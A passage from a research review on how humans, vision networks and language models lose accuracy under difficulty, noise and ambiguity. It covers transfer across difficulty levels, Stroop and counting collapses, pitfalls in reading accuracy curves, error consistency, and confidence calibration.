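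In a fairer comparison, the models used the five-point scale too. When the sentences became ambiguous, people's ratings shifted strongly towards "mostly ambiguous", while GPT-4o's shifted slightly and Llama 3.1's hardly at all. In a second task with 62 pairs of items, Shore and colleagues had models judge whether one sentence follows from another. The models flagged between 0 and 21 per cent of the ambiguous cases, even when asked about ambiguity.

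### Training on easier or harder problems

Researchers have done more controlled work on difficulty than on uncertainty. The two differ because the highest possible accuracy stays at 100 per cent as algebra problems get harder, so better training could in principle prevent the whole fall in accuracy.

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, measured difficulty by how models had done in the past. They collected the results of thousands of models on six sets of questions, covering mathematics, science and reasoning, and fitted a formula from educational testing. It gives the probability that a model with ability *θ* correctly answers a question with difficulty *β* as

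1/(1 + e^(−(*θ* − *β*)))

A model answers a question correctly half the time when its ability equals the question's difficulty, and 73 per cent of the time when its ability is one unit higher. Fitting the formula to all the results at once gives a difficulty for every question and an ability for every model.

The researchers divided each set of questions into ten levels of difficulty. They fine-tuned a model on one level, tested it on the other nine and compared it with the same model before fine-tuning. They did this for every level and for seven models with between 1 and 14 billion parameters (adjustable connection strengths). Fine-tuning helped most on neighbouring levels. The benefit shrank as the gap between training and test levels grew, whether the test questions were easier or harder, and sometimes fine-tuning made models worse. On one set of reasoning questions, models fine-tuned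 on the hardest levels did worse on easy questions than before fine-tuning. On a set of school science questions, fine-tuning on any one level made almost no difference to performance on the others.

This is evidence of weak carry-over, but it doesn't measure the transfer gap. Kordi and colleagues did not train a model on part of a level and test it on the rest, so there is no matched comparison group. The training sets were also small, from about 76 questions per level in the smallest collection to about 1,200 in the largest. The hardest level may include questions with a wrong answer key or two defensible answers, since models would often fail those too. Fine-tuning on such questions could lower accuracy for reasons mostly unrelated to difficulty.

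Kordi and colleagues contrast their result with earlier studies led by Hase, Sun, Zhe Yang, Pikus and Ding, which had reached conflicting conclusions. A seventh study, *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training makes rewarded attempts more likely. The table compares all seven studies, and its first five rows follow Kordi and colleagues' summary.

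| Study | What set the difficulty | Training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hase (2024) | People and models | Fine-tuning, examples in the prompt, and simple classifiers on the model's activity | On hard problems, easy training does almost as well as hard training |
| Sun (2024) | People | Reinforcement learning | Training only on easy tasks can beat training on all of them |
| Zhe Yang (2024) | People | Fine-tuning and examples in the prompt | Hard training makes models more consistent on easier problems than easy training does |
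| Pikus (2025) | Models | Reinforcement learning | Training on the hardest problems works best |
| Ding (2024) | People and models | Fine-tuning | Training carries over to problems of similar difficulty |
| Kordi and colleagues | Models | Fine-tuning | Training carries over poorly to distant levels |
| Chen and colleagues | Five levels built from a set of competition problems | Reinforcement learning | Hard training carries over to easy problems, but easy training doesn't carry over to hard ones |

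### What could explain the disagreement

Some of the results are compatible because the studies made different comparisons. Hase and colleagues compared training on easy problems with training on hard ones, while Kordi and colleagues compared training with no training. If neither kind of training helps much on hard problems, training on easy problems does "almost as well" as training on hard ones even though it carries over poorly.

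Studies also differ in which problems they count as hard. Kordi and colleagues found that human measures of difficulty were only weakly related to how hard problems were for models. The number of steps in the solution, for example, had a correlation of 0.49 with difficulty for models in one set of mathematics problems and −0.08 in another. If a model is trained on problems for younger pupils and tested on problems for older ones, the two sets may therefore be about equally hard for it. Good performance on the second set would then not be evidence of transfer to harder problems.

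The training method may matter even more. Chen and colleagues' larger model got 68.8 per cent of competition problems right before extra training and 74.0 per cent after reinforcement learning. It got only 23.6 per cent right after fine-tuning on bare questions and answers, and 42.0 per cent after fine-tuning on worked solutions from another model. Fine-tuning can thus damage a model's existing way of solving problems, whatever the difficulty of the examples. Such damage may explain some of the losses that Kordi and colleagues attribute to a gap in difficulty.

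Reinforcement learning seems to have taught the model little new. Training on a tenth of the training problems raised its accuracy to 73.6 per cent, almost as much as training on all of them. Training directly on the test problems gave 74.0 per cent, no better than using the ordinary training set. Chen and colleagues conclude that the benchmarks are poor tests of generalisation. The results could also mean that training mostly made the model more reliable at using skills it already had.

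Harder problems might also be more useful in reinforcement learning because of how the training works. Chen's and Pikus's teams both used GRPO, a method in which the model attempts each problem several times and training strengthens the attempts that score above the group's average. If all the attempts are right, none is above average and the model learns almost nothing. A model that solves a problem 99 per cent of the time will get 16 attempts out of 16 right in 85 per cent of cases, while a problem it solves half the time almost always produces both right and wrong attempts. The model also learns nothing from problems it never solves, so the most useful problems are those that the particular model finds hard but can sometimes solve.

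This explanation doesn't cover Sun and colleagues' success with easy tasks. According to Kordi and colleagues, the reward model, a separate network that scores answers, carried over to harder problems, but models fine-tuned on easy data did not necessarily solve those problems well. It may be easier to recognise a good solution to a hard problem than to write one.

Chen and colleagues' finding is less firm than it looks in the table. They report that models trained on different difficulty levels had nearly identical average scores across all five levels. If so, any gains the hard-trained models made on hard problems were either small or cancelled by losses elsewhere. In a second experiment, models trained on harder levels had higher averages, but for each model the researchers picked the stage of training that scored best on the test itself.

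Reinforcement learning also doesn't always generalize better than fine-tuning. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?*, Lin, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) trained models on planning problems written as graphs or code, then tested them on equivalent problems in ordinary language. Reinforcement learning gave the highest accuracy in the format used for training, but its lead over other methods shrank when the format changed.

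### Ink colours in long lists

Accuracy can also collapse when a task gets longer, even though the evidence about each item is as strong as before. In *Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention* (2025; published in PNAS Nexus in 2026), Patel, Wang and Fan gave language models the Stroop task, a classic test of attention in which a person sees words such as RED printed in blue ink and has to name the ink color. Reading is so automatic that people have to suppress the word to answer correctly.

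The main tests used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were current when the work began. Each picture contained between one and 40 words. When every word was in ink that didn't match the colour it named, GPT-4o named 91 per cent of the colours correctly in lists of five words, 57 per cent in lists of ten and 15 per cent in lists of 40, according to the PNAS Nexus press release *AI fails classic attention test*. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed accurate up to 20 words but got only 24 per cent right at 40. People stay about 95 per cent accurate even in tests lasting up to an hour, according to TechRadar's *AIs like ChatGPT fall apart in classic 'Stroop' psychological test*.

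The ink was no fainter in the longer lists, so the highest possible accuracy was still 100 per cent. Dolan (2026) reports in *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test* that the models named the colours of strings of X's almost perfectly, so they could see the colours and keep their place in the list. This makes it unlikely that longer lists made the colours harder to make out, for instance because the words were smaller. Accuracy collapsed only when the list was long and the words conflicted with the ink colours.

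The models made these errors by reading the words rather than guessing. In lists that mixed matching and mismatched words, accuracy on the mismatched ones fell to nearly zero, which is worse than picking colours at random.

Patel and colleagues conclude that transformers, the type of network these models use, lack the executive control that lets people hold on to a goal and suppress a habit. The results fit this explanation but don't establish it, because the researchers compared the behaviour of finished models and didn't test whether changing a network's design would stop the collapse. Patel told Dolan that models could probably handle longer lists reliably with more training data. In Patel's view, that would be a task-specific skill rather than general control.

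### Whether newer models still fail

In September 2025 the team ran a smaller test on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and found only slight improvements. TechRadar notes that GPT-5 made no errors when it wrote and ran a program to read the colours. Patel regards this as avoiding the test, as a person could by blurring their eyes. The program is still a good solution for someone who only needs the right colours.

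Those models are more than a year old, and later studies have had mixed results. *CogBattery* (2026) used a plain-text version of the Stroop task. Models' accuracy fell from 92.6 per cent on matching items to 55.5 on mismatched ones, while people's fell only from 97.6 to 92.5. On mismatched items, models answered with the word itself 37.6 per cent of the time and people 4.2 per cent. The difference was much smaller, about 9 percentage points, for models with at least 27 billion parameters, so the weakness may shrink as models grow.

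A model can fail even without a long list. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) tested the vision-language model CLIP on more than 23,000 pictures of colour words, nearly all in ink that didn't match the word. CLIP identified the word in 99.5 per cent of them and the ink colour in 15.9 per cent. Captions may repeat the words in a picture more often than they describe their colour, which would explain why a model that learned from captions identifies the word more accurately.

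The strongest models of late 2026 still make some mistakes with coloured text. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple tasks. One task was to list the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign, and several models got it wrong. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of questions correctly on a single attempt, but averaged 85.8 per cent when they had to be right every time across repeated attempts and four variants of each task.

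Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with it than with text. Kelly and colleagues built the test from tasks that at least one of five slightly older models had failed, so it overstates how often models fail at simple tasks. The neon sign also doesn't repeat Patel and colleagues' experiment, which needed long lists of words that conflict with their ink colour.

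### Losing count

Accuracy collapsed even more sharply in a test on newer models that involved no conflict. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) asked 205 models to count identical items, such as a row of a's separated by commas. They increased the length step by step to find the point at which a model stopped giving the exact number more than half the time. In half of the measurements, this point was 50 items or fewer, and the highest was 627. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, reached 317.

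Accuracy stayed near 100 per cent up to that point, apart from isolated slips. It then dropped from above 80 to below 20 per cent over a range of lengths typically a tenth of the model's limit. Occasional independent slips can't produce such a steep drop. If a model missed each item with a small probability *ε*, it would count *n* items correctly with probability (1 − *ε*)^*n*. A model that was right half the time at 50 items would then be right 80 per cent of the time at 16 items and 20 per cent at 116, a range of 100 items. The observed drop would span only about five items.

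Across 77 models that could answer with or without reasoning first, the median change in the counting limit with reasoning was zero, although reasoning used over 200 times as much text. Dai and Fan argue that written notes help only when a model can tie them to a place in the list, which it cannot do when the items are identical. The same models could follow chains of instructions several times longer than their counting limits when each step had a result they could write down.

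The limit also depended on details that don't affect the count. One model counted to 89 when commas separated the items but only to 19 when section signs (§) did. Dai and Fan measured activity inside six open models and found that the early layers still carried a rough signal of the true count after the answers had gone wrong. In the last layer, the same kind of measurement fell as the true count rose, so the later layers had lost information that the early layers still had.

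## How to read an accuracy curve

Accuracy in Dai and Fan's counting test collapsed within a few items, while accuracy on Lohn's blurred photographs fell in a nearly straight line. These shapes alone don't show that the first fall was brittle and the second graceful, because the shape of an accuracy curve also depends on the units of noise, how the experimenter averages the answers, how easy the test was at the start, and what the solver had seen before the experiment. Two solvers that generalise equally well can therefore produce very different curves.

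### Units of noise

In one of his tests, Lohn hid part of each photograph behind a square, which he widened in equal steps up to 150 pixels. Accuracy fell slowly at first and then faster. He warns that this trend may be deceptive, because doubling the square's width quadruples the area it hides. If accuracy fell in exact proportion to the hidden area, a plot against area would be a straight line, but a plot against width would bend downwards.

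The units can even change how two solvers compare on the same pictures. Suppose a network's accuracy falls from 90 to 45 per cent as the noise doubles from 0.05 to 0.1, and a person's accuracy falls by the same amount as the noise doubles from 0.2 to 0.4. In ordinary units, the network's fall is four times as steep. On a logarithmic scale, where every doubling takes up the same width, the two falls are equally steep. Accuracy at a given noise level is a safer basis for comparison than steepness, because the person is far more accurate at 0.1 on either scale.

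The same caution applies to a result in *Same Compression Principle, Different Geometry* (2026). As uniform noise increased, a measure of generalisation changed gradually in people and more sharply in ordinary networks, with networks trained on noise mostly in between. Ordinary networks start to fail at lower noise levels than people do, so a logarithmic noise scale might make this difference in sharpness look smaller.

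### A scale based on human accuracy

Blur, noise and low contrast have no common unit, so it is hard to say whether a model is more robust to one than to another. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) propose ranking distortions by how much harder they make pictures for people. They used the human answers that Geirhos and colleagues had collected for their 2021 comparison.

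If *a* is a person's accuracy, the log-odds of a correct answer are ln(*a*/(1 − *a*)). The score of a distortion is

(mean log-odds on distorted pictures − mean log-odds on clean pictures) / spread of the log-odds on clean pictures

where the spread is a standard deviation. For example, an accuracy of 95.3 per cent has log-odds of 3 and an accuracy of 73 per cent has log-odds of 1. With a spread of 0.5, a fall from the first to the second gives a score of about −4. In the actual data, the mean log-odds on clean pictures were 2.14, or about 89.5 per cent correct, and the spread was 0.28. A distortion that lowers accuracy to 73 per cent then scores about −4.1, and one that reduces people to guessing among the 16 categories scores about −17.

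Log-odds give more weight to changes near the top of the range. A fall from 98 to 96 per cent counts as much as a fall from 60 to 42, since both roughly halve the odds. Dividing by the spread does not change the ranking, because the divisor is the same for every distortion.

Xu and colleagues then used a statistical procedure that looks for clusters, and it sorted the scores into four regimes:

- Reference: clean or lightly distorted pictures, on which people's accuracy varies no more than usual.
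- Near-OOD: pictures that lower people's accuracy moderately.
- Far-OOD: a transitional range in which accuracy falls at different rates for different distortions.
- Extreme-OOD: pictures on which people are only guessing.

The boundaries between the clusters depend partly on which distortion levels the original experimenters tested. The far-OOD cluster is loose, probably because few conditions fall there. If the experimenters had tested more conditions, the clusters might have merged.

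A more basic objection is that the scale is defined by people's accuracy. If slightly thicker fog halved people's accuracy, the scale would place the two fogs far apart. People's log-odds, plotted against the score, therefore always form a straight line, and any model that fails under different conditions looks erratic by comparison. A scale defined by a network's accuracy would make that network look steady and people erratic. Xu and colleagues criticise an earlier scale for being tied to one arbitrary network, and theirs is better for measuring how closely models resemble people. But it cannot support their further claim that human vision degrades gracefully. Testing that claim requires plotting accuracy against the physical distortion or, better, against the accuracy ceiling.

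The scale can also make a limit of human vision look like a lack of information in the picture. Xu and colleagues say that extreme-OOD pictures, including those at 1 per cent contrast, lack enough information for recognition. But VGG-16 scored well above chance at that contrast in the 2017 experiment by Geirhos and colleagues.

### Pass marks

Accuracy can also drop suddenly because of how success is measured. Suppose the marks in a class have a standard deviation of 3, the pass mark is 50, and the average mark falls from 60 to 40 in steps of 5. The share of students who pass goes from almost 100 per cent to 95, 50, 5 and almost zero. Accuracy has a similar threshold, because an answer counts as right or wrong however narrowly the solver chose it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes this effect in language models that seem to gain an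 ability suddenly as they grow.

Some sudden changes in accuracy also appear when performance is measured in other ways. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested language models on two sets of exam questions at different points in their training. Accuracy began to rise only once a model's error in predicting text had fallen below a certain value. The probability the model gave to the correct answer began to improve at the same point, as did the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the correct answer. The study concerns learning, but the same check works for noise. If an experimenter records probabilities as well as choices and both show a sudden drop, the drop is not caused by scoring each answer as simply right or wrong.

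### What averaging hides

Suppose ten solvers take a test with ten increasing levels of noise. Each solver scores 95 per cent up to a certain level, different for each solver, and then drops to 50 per cent. The group's average falls steadily from 95 to 50, by 4.5 points per level, even though each solver's accuracy drops all at once.

*Slow or sudden*, a review of learning curves in neuroscience, traces warnings about group averages back to the 1930s. These warnings still apply. *Revisiting Hebb* reports that the group improves gradually in almost every experiment on memory for repeated lists, but this doesn't guarantee that any individual improved gradually.

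Smith and Ell (2015), in *One Giant Leap for Categorizers*, show how to recover the jumps in each person's accuracy. People had to discover a rule for sorting striped patches, and the researchers scored them in blocks of six trials. They lined up the curves at the block where each person began consistently getting at least five out of six right, instead of averaging everyone's first block, then everyone's second. Average accuracy was 56 per cent before that point and 97 per cent after it, and most of the change came between two successive blocks.

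Lining up curves in this way can exaggerate a jump, because a high-scoring block just before the chosen point would have counted as part of the successful run. The blocks before that point therefore look worse than they should. Smith and Ell simulated learners whose true accuracy they knew, and found that the exaggeration was negligible for jumps as large as those they had observed.

The same method would work for noise curves, with each solver's curve lined up at its largest drop, but it would be more likely to exaggerate the drop. With 20 trials per level, a solver whose true accuracy is 70 per cent at all ten levels will typically show a drop of about 20 points somewhere by chance. Simulating solvers whose accuracy declines gradually would show how large a drop to expect from chance.

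A single solver's curve is also an average, because it combines results from many pictures. A network might recognise each photograph reliably up to some amount of blur and never beyond it. If that amount differs between photographs, the network's accuracy over a thousand photographs will still fall smoothly as blur increases.

Two copies of a network that differ only in their random starting points can learn different things. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), training runs tended either to succeed or to fail. As the networks got larger, the average result over many runs improved smoothly, but the most common result jumped. An experimenter who trains one network of each size will probably see the jump, even though the chance of success grew gradually. The average is the better guide to what a newly trained network will do, though how any one network behaves is clearer from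 the individual runs.

In 2017, Geirhos and colleagues averaged the results of five people but reported each network separately. This would make the human curve look smoother even if people and networks degraded in the same way. But averaging doesn't change how far accuracy falls, so it can't explain why noise reduced VGG-16's accuracy so much more than people's.

### Floors, ceilings and careless errors

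A solver whose accuracy starts near the guessing rate can lose only a few points before it reaches that rate. In a test with two possible answers, where guessing gives 50 per cent, a weak network that falls from 60 to 55 per cent loses 5 points, while a strong one that falls from 95 to 80 loses 15. But the weak network has lost half of its advantage over guessing, and the strong one a third.

The top of the scale causes the opposite problem. A solver's accuracy with two possible answers is Φ(*d*), where *d* is the strength of its evidence relative to its noise and Φ(*d*) is the share of a standard bell curve below *d*. Solvers with a *d* of 4 and 2 score 100 and 98 per cent on clean pictures, so they look almost equally accurate. If noise halves *d* for both, the first loses 2 points and the second loses 14. If noise halves *d* again, the first loses another 14 points. Its curve is flat and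 then drops, although its evidence weakened by the same factor each time.

People also make careless errors, which psychologists call lapses. Someone who looks away on a share *λ* of trials and guesses between two answers will have an accuracy of

(1 − *λ*) · *p* + *λ*/2

where *p* is the accuracy on the other trials. *Psychophysical measurements in children* gives the example of a 5 per cent lapse rate, which lowers the highest possible score to 97.5 per cent. As *Four Theorems on the Psychometric Function* explains, lapses compress the whole curve vertically. With a lapse rate of 10 per cent, a fall from 100 to 60 becomes a fall from 95 to 59, so a careless person looks slightly more robust than an attentive one.

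The simplest way to correct for lapses is to estimate the lapse rate from errors on the easiest items, but *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* points out that people may get these items wrong because they are still too hard to see. The experimenter therefore has to make items easier until accuracy stops rising. The method also assumes that people lapse equally often at every noise level. If they lose motivation when the pictures become very noisy, the extra lapses will make their vision look more sensitive to noise than it is.

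### What people saw before the experiment

People have a lifetime of unrecorded experience with noise, so a network's drop in accuracy on foggy pictures may measure extrapolation, while a person's drop on the same pictures measures interpolation or simply practice. People may find a distortion easy because it removes little information or because they know it well, so ranking distortions by human accuracy doesn't solve this problem.

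In *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness*, Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2022) tested whether robustness comes from accumulated experience, in which case young children should have much less of it than adults. They showed 146 children aged 4 to 15 pictures with salt-and-pepper noise or eidolon distortions, each for 300 milliseconds. Even the four- to six-year-olds were very robust and did better than networks trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million pictures. The researchers conclude that experience with distorted images is unlikely to fully explain robustness.

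The conclusion is reasonable, though the comparison favoured the children. To avoid discouraging them, the researchers used only photographs that at least two adults had recognised in earlier experiments, but they did not similarly select photographs that networks had recognised. They also gave the children a story to explain the distortion, such as that someone had left the pictures out in the rain.

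It is also unclear how much a young child has seen. Huber and colleagues estimated that children have seen few images relative to the training sets of the most robust networks, but any such estimate depends on what counts as one image. At one image per minute and twelve waking hours a day, a five-year-old has seen about 1.3 million, the size of ImageNet. At one per second, the number is 79 million. Children may also have inherited some of their robustness through evolution, whereas a network starts from scratch.

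### Whether people and models fail on the same pictures

Two solvers with identical accuracy curves may get different pictures wrong. A common measure of this is error consistency, which counts how often two solvers are both right or both wrong and corrects for chance:

error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If two solvers each get 80 per cent right and their errors are unrelated, they will both be right or both be wrong on 68 per cent of the pictures. If they are instead both right or both wrong on 84 per cent, their error consistency is 0.5. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) proves that two equally accurate solvers would have this value if one copied the other's result on half of the pictures and answered independently on the rest.

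Xu and colleagues calculated error consistency for 31 models in each regime. They also measured how often two solvers gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. The models included convolutional networks (an older design that builds up a picture from small patches), vision transformers (which can relate distant patches directly), and vision-language models.

| Regime | Agreement among people | Agreement between models and people |
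|---|---|---|
| Reference | Few errors to compare | Few errors to compare, and models are usually more accurate |
| Near-OOD | Similar for all distortions, with many shared wrong answers | Lower, with transformers behind the other two groups |
| Far-OOD | More variable, with fewer shared wrong answers | Lower, with convolutional networks behind the other two groups |
| Extreme-OOD | Very low | Left out of the rankings, because people were guessing |

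No model agreed with people as well as people agreed with each other. Xu and colleagues suggest that mild distortions mostly affect pictures that were already borderline, so everyone gets the same ones wrong, often with the same wrong answer. Under strong distortions, errors depend more on the individual viewer. People's patterns of confusion also depended more on a distortion's difficulty than on its type, which gives some support for grouping distortions by difficulty.

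In the far-OOD regime, under strong blur and uniform noise, convolutional networks' error consistency with people was close to zero, but this result is hard to interpret. Error consistency can't be high when two solvers differ greatly in accuracy. If people get half of the pictures right and a network gets a tenth right, the highest possible value is 0.2, even if people recognise every picture that the network does. The low agreement may therefore be partly due to the networks' large drop in accuracy.

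These networks also rarely gave the same answer as people on pictures that both got wrong. This is better evidence of a real difference, but it may have a simple cause. A network that answers "bottle" to nearly everything, as AlexNet did under strong noise, will hardly ever share a person's mistake except by chance.

Small samples add to the uncertainty. Klein and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for the 52 models in the 2021 comparison. The gap between people and machines remained, but every model's interval overlapped those of its neighbours in the ranking. Even with 400 trials, the interval for a pair of solvers is about 0.2 wide, roughly the size of the gap between people and machines. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials per solver, at a difficulty where accuracy is about 75 per cent and never above 90. Xu and colleagues compared whole families of models, which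 averages out some of the noise, but each of their conditions included only four people, and adding more models doesn't make up for having so few people.

### Whether confidence falls with the evidence

A fall in accuracy does less harm if the solver's confidence falls with it, because the solver or its user can then set doubtful cases aside. Classifiers usually learn from pictures that have one label each, so they get no direct information about which pictures are ambiguous.

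For *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019), Peterson, Battleday and colleagues collected about 50 human judgements for each of 10,000 tiny photographs and trained eight kinds of network on the full spread of answers. If 35 people saw a cat and 15 a dog, they trained the network to give "cat" a probability of 0.7. They also trained control networks on the same photographs with one label each.

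The researchers then tested both groups of networks on photographs that differed more and more from the training set. In the most distant set, for example, the networks had to class a zebra as a horse. Accuracy fell from 83.5 to 49.4 per cent in the control group and from 84.5 to 51.4 per cent in the group trained on the spread of answers, so the richer labels prevented only 1 point of a 34-point fall. The labels had a larger effect on confidence. On the most distant set, the typical probability assigned to the right answer, calculated from the average penalty, was about 6 per cent in the control group and 17 per cent in the other. The networks trained on the spread of answers were also much less confident when they were wrong, and only slightly less confident when they were right.

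These photographs were unfamiliar rather than noisier, so the experiment didn't test an uncertainty shift. But it does show that the same change in training can affect accuracy and confidence very differently. In Giguère and Love's experiments, by contrast, people learned better when the feedback concealed the ambiguity.

Mendes, Romano and Garlan (2025), in *Uncertainty Estimation by Human Perception versus Neural Models*, compared people's uncertainty about each picture with that of neural networks. They measured human uncertainty by how much people disagreed about a picture, and a network's by how widely it spread its probabilities. On three sets of pictures, the highest correlations between the two were 0.24, 0.005 and 0.35. The last set was a true uncertainty shift, because its pictures were noisy and the network had trained only on the originals.

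On average, people and networks were more uncertain about noisy or ambiguous pictures, but they differed on which pictures they were most uncertain about. The correlations probably understate the real agreement, because two of the three sets had only about four to six human judgements per picture. Four judgements can produce only five patterns of disagreement, so they measure ambiguity crudely. Training the networks on the spread of human answers raised the correlations to 0.34, 0.09 and 0.47.

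Newer models do better on simple tasks. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) tested four models that accept pictures, including Gemini Flash 3, in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*. The models score each possible answer, and the researchers measured confidence as the difference between two answers' scores. The tasks included deciding which of two patches had more contrast and which of two circles was larger.

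If this difference reflects a noisy reading of the evidence, then as the evidence gets stronger, confidence should rise when the answer is right and fall when it is wrong. A solver gets a very clear case wrong only if its reading falls on the wrong side of the boundary, and that reading is usually close to the boundary. The researchers found this pattern in all but one of the combinations of model and simple visual task they analysed.

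Only part of the pattern held in a test with blurred pictures. Two of the models answered questions about simple objects, such as whether a picture showed equal numbers of two kinds. Among equally blurred pictures, greater confidence still went with greater accuracy. But as the pictures became clearer, confidence in wrong answers stayed level or rose slightly instead of falling. Kumaran and colleagues don't count this as a failure, because blur removes information without favouring either answer, and nobody knows how confident an ideal solver would be in this task.

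In another test, they told one model to withhold its answer to a contrast question unless it had at least a 60 per cent chance of being right. The model withheld 87.7 per cent of its answers, and 99.95 per cent of the rest were correct, a result the researchers call near-optimal. But 91.2 per cent of the withheld answers were also correct, so a model that followed the instruction accurately would have withheld very few. The model was good at ranking its answers by confidence, but its confidence didn't match how often it was right.

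These experiments don't show whether the models allow for the reliability of the evidence, because its strength and reliability always changed together. Kumaran and colleagues describe a test that would vary the two separately and compare answers with the same difference in scores. If the model allows for reliability, those answers will be equally accurate at every noise level. If the difference reflects only the raw evidence, they will be less accurate when the noise is high, and the model will be overconfident in them.

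### Tests that separate the explanations

When accuracy falls at a new level of uncertainty, an experimenter can look for the cause by retraining the learner, measuring how much weight it gives each cue, or removing the part that seems responsible.

| Test | Result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain at the test's level | Accuracy recovers | The information was there, and the earlier training had not taught the learner to use it |
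| | Accuracy stays low | Too little information remains, or the learner has a limit that this training doesn't remove |
| Measure the weight of each cue | Weights change with reliability by the right amount | The learner adjusts for uncertainty, and the fall has another cause |
| | Weights stay at their training values | The learner is applying an outdated rule |
| | Most weight is on a cue that the noise destroys | The learner neglects other evidence that has survived |
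| Remove a suspected mechanism | Only performance under noise suffers | The mechanism supports robustness |
| | Nothing changes | The mechanism isn't needed, or another one replaces it |
| | Performance suffers everywhere | The removal did general damage, and the cause remains unknown |

In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) generated nearly 20,000 images of handwritten digits that could be read as either of two numbers, such as 3 or 5, and collected answers from 246 people. These images have no true answer, so the researchers scored networks on how well they predicted people's answers. Retraining on part of the images improved predictions for the rest by about 20 points. In one network, the correlation between its uncertainty and people's rose from 0.08 to 0.74, and it lost no accuracy on ordinary digits.

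The original mismatch was therefore mostly due to training, at least for that network. But the new test images came from the same generator as the retraining images, so the experiment can't show whether the network would recognise other kinds of ambiguity. If retraining had failed, the next step would have been to check whether any other solver does better on the same images. The same failure would be harder to interpret in people, because practice on ambiguous cases can be worse for them than practice on clear ones.

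Researchers can measure the weight of a cue by making two cues point to slightly different answers, as Orhan and Ma did with their two groups of input units, or by suppressing one cue and recording the loss of accuracy. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) used suppression to compare people with the network ResNet-50, and found clear differences in how much they relied on each kind of visual feature, though it included only four people. Suppression also makes pictures unfamiliar, so a network may do badly on pictures without texture either because it relies on texture or because it was not trained on pictures like them. Retraining on the suppressed pictures would help to distinguish the two.

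One way to test whether a mechanism helps a network become robust is to train a second network without it. *ConwayNet* (2026) did this for lateral inhibition, in which active units dampen their neighbours. In shallow image networks, lateral inhibition raised accuracy under noise by more than 10 points on every set of pictures. In a deeper network the gain was smaller. In a third design, it raised accuracy under two kinds of noise but lowered it under another, and it lowered accuracy on clean data by about two points. A claim that lateral inhibition makes networks robust would therefore need to specify the network and the noise.

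Removing a mechanism after training shows whether the finished network depends on it, as when Findling and Wyart switched off the internal noise in their networks. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) applied this method to the confidence that a language model states in words. At two places in the text where the researchers suspected that the model stored its confidence, they replaced its internal activity with an average over 50 confident and 50 unconfident answers. This partly disrupted the stated confidence, while the same replacement at a neighbouring place had no effect, which makes general damage an unlikely explanation. The disruption may have been only partial because the model stores its confidence in several layers or has another way of working it out.
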